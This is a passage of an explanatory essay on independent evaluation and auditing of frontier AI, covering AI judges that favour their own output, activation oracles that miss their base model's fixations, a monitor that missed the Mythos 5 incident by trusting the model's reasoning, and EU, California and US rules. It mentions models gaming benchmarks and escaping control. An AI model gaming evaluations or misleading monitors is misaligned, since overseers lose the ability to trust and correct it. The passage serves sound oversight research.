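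One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little computation and no web search. More effort might have changed both scores. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have produced useful results.

AI models used as evaluators can also be biased in their own favor. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another may get similarly lenient grades.

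Two models from the same developer are usually trained on much of the same text and with similar scoring systems. If those systems overrate confident writing, the model under test learns to write confidently, and the model judging it learns to treat confidence as a sign of quality. The judging model then approves the answers most affected by the flaw.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates this problem. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle from a model with a fixation on Italian food and another from a model with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from and catch the other. The pattern held in 20 more models that each had a secret word. A plausible reason is that an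 oracle treats whatever was already in its base model as normal. Using a different base model would help in the experiment, but an investigator can't know which base model is free of a fault that nobody has noticed.

An evaluator can share a model's error because the two have a common origin or because the evaluator has read the model's reasoning. One of the monitors that Anthropic tested after the Mythos 5 incident would have missed it, because the monitor read the model's reasoning and accepted that the environment was simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without that reasoning mostly recognized that the environment was real. An AI judge should therefore see what an agent did before it reads the agent's explanation.

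### Proposals for independent audits

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to argue that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune (2026) put it. According to The Decoder, Brundage thinks insurers and large customers could demand audits even if no law requires them, much as lenders insist on audited accounts from private companies. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. These employees may know best what needs checking, but their money raises a question about AVERI's independence.

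*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which has coauthors at dozens of organizations, proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would also state how much confidence each audit deserves on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. According to a summary of the paper, the proposal makes the lowest level a baseline and the next one a near-term goal for leading developers.

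Such a label would show readers how much an audit had checked, but only the last level of the scale addresses the hardest problem, a developer trying to game the audit. In 2025 METR said its own review practices would not be robust to this.

AVERI also argues that auditors should examine whole organizations as well as individual models, a point Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*. A model can pass every test while its developer leaves a monitor switched off, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

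Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing AI systems before the science can support it. Financial auditors compare accounts with established rules, but AI developers do not make standard claims about whether a model might escape human control, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. A good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Cotra values outside evaluators, but argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to trust the evaluators' private judgment. Heavy redaction therefore does more harm than it appears to, because it keeps other researchers from checking whether the evaluators' methods are sound.

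### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act lets developers do this testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice also calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines. Under Article 92, it can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and the developer cannot veto what they tell the Commission.

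California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Listed American companies must offer their employees a similar channel for concerns about accounting. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require an independent audit either.

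The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators would not depend on developers for their salaries or access, which answers much of what Gyges says about METR. They could still be captured more slowly, for instance if they hoped for jobs at the companies they evaluated. The government would also have to compete with those companies for the few people who can do the work, and evaluators who can't interpret what they see would add cost without adding much scrutiny.

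The bill is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By METR's best estimate, Anthropic's models are already improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025.
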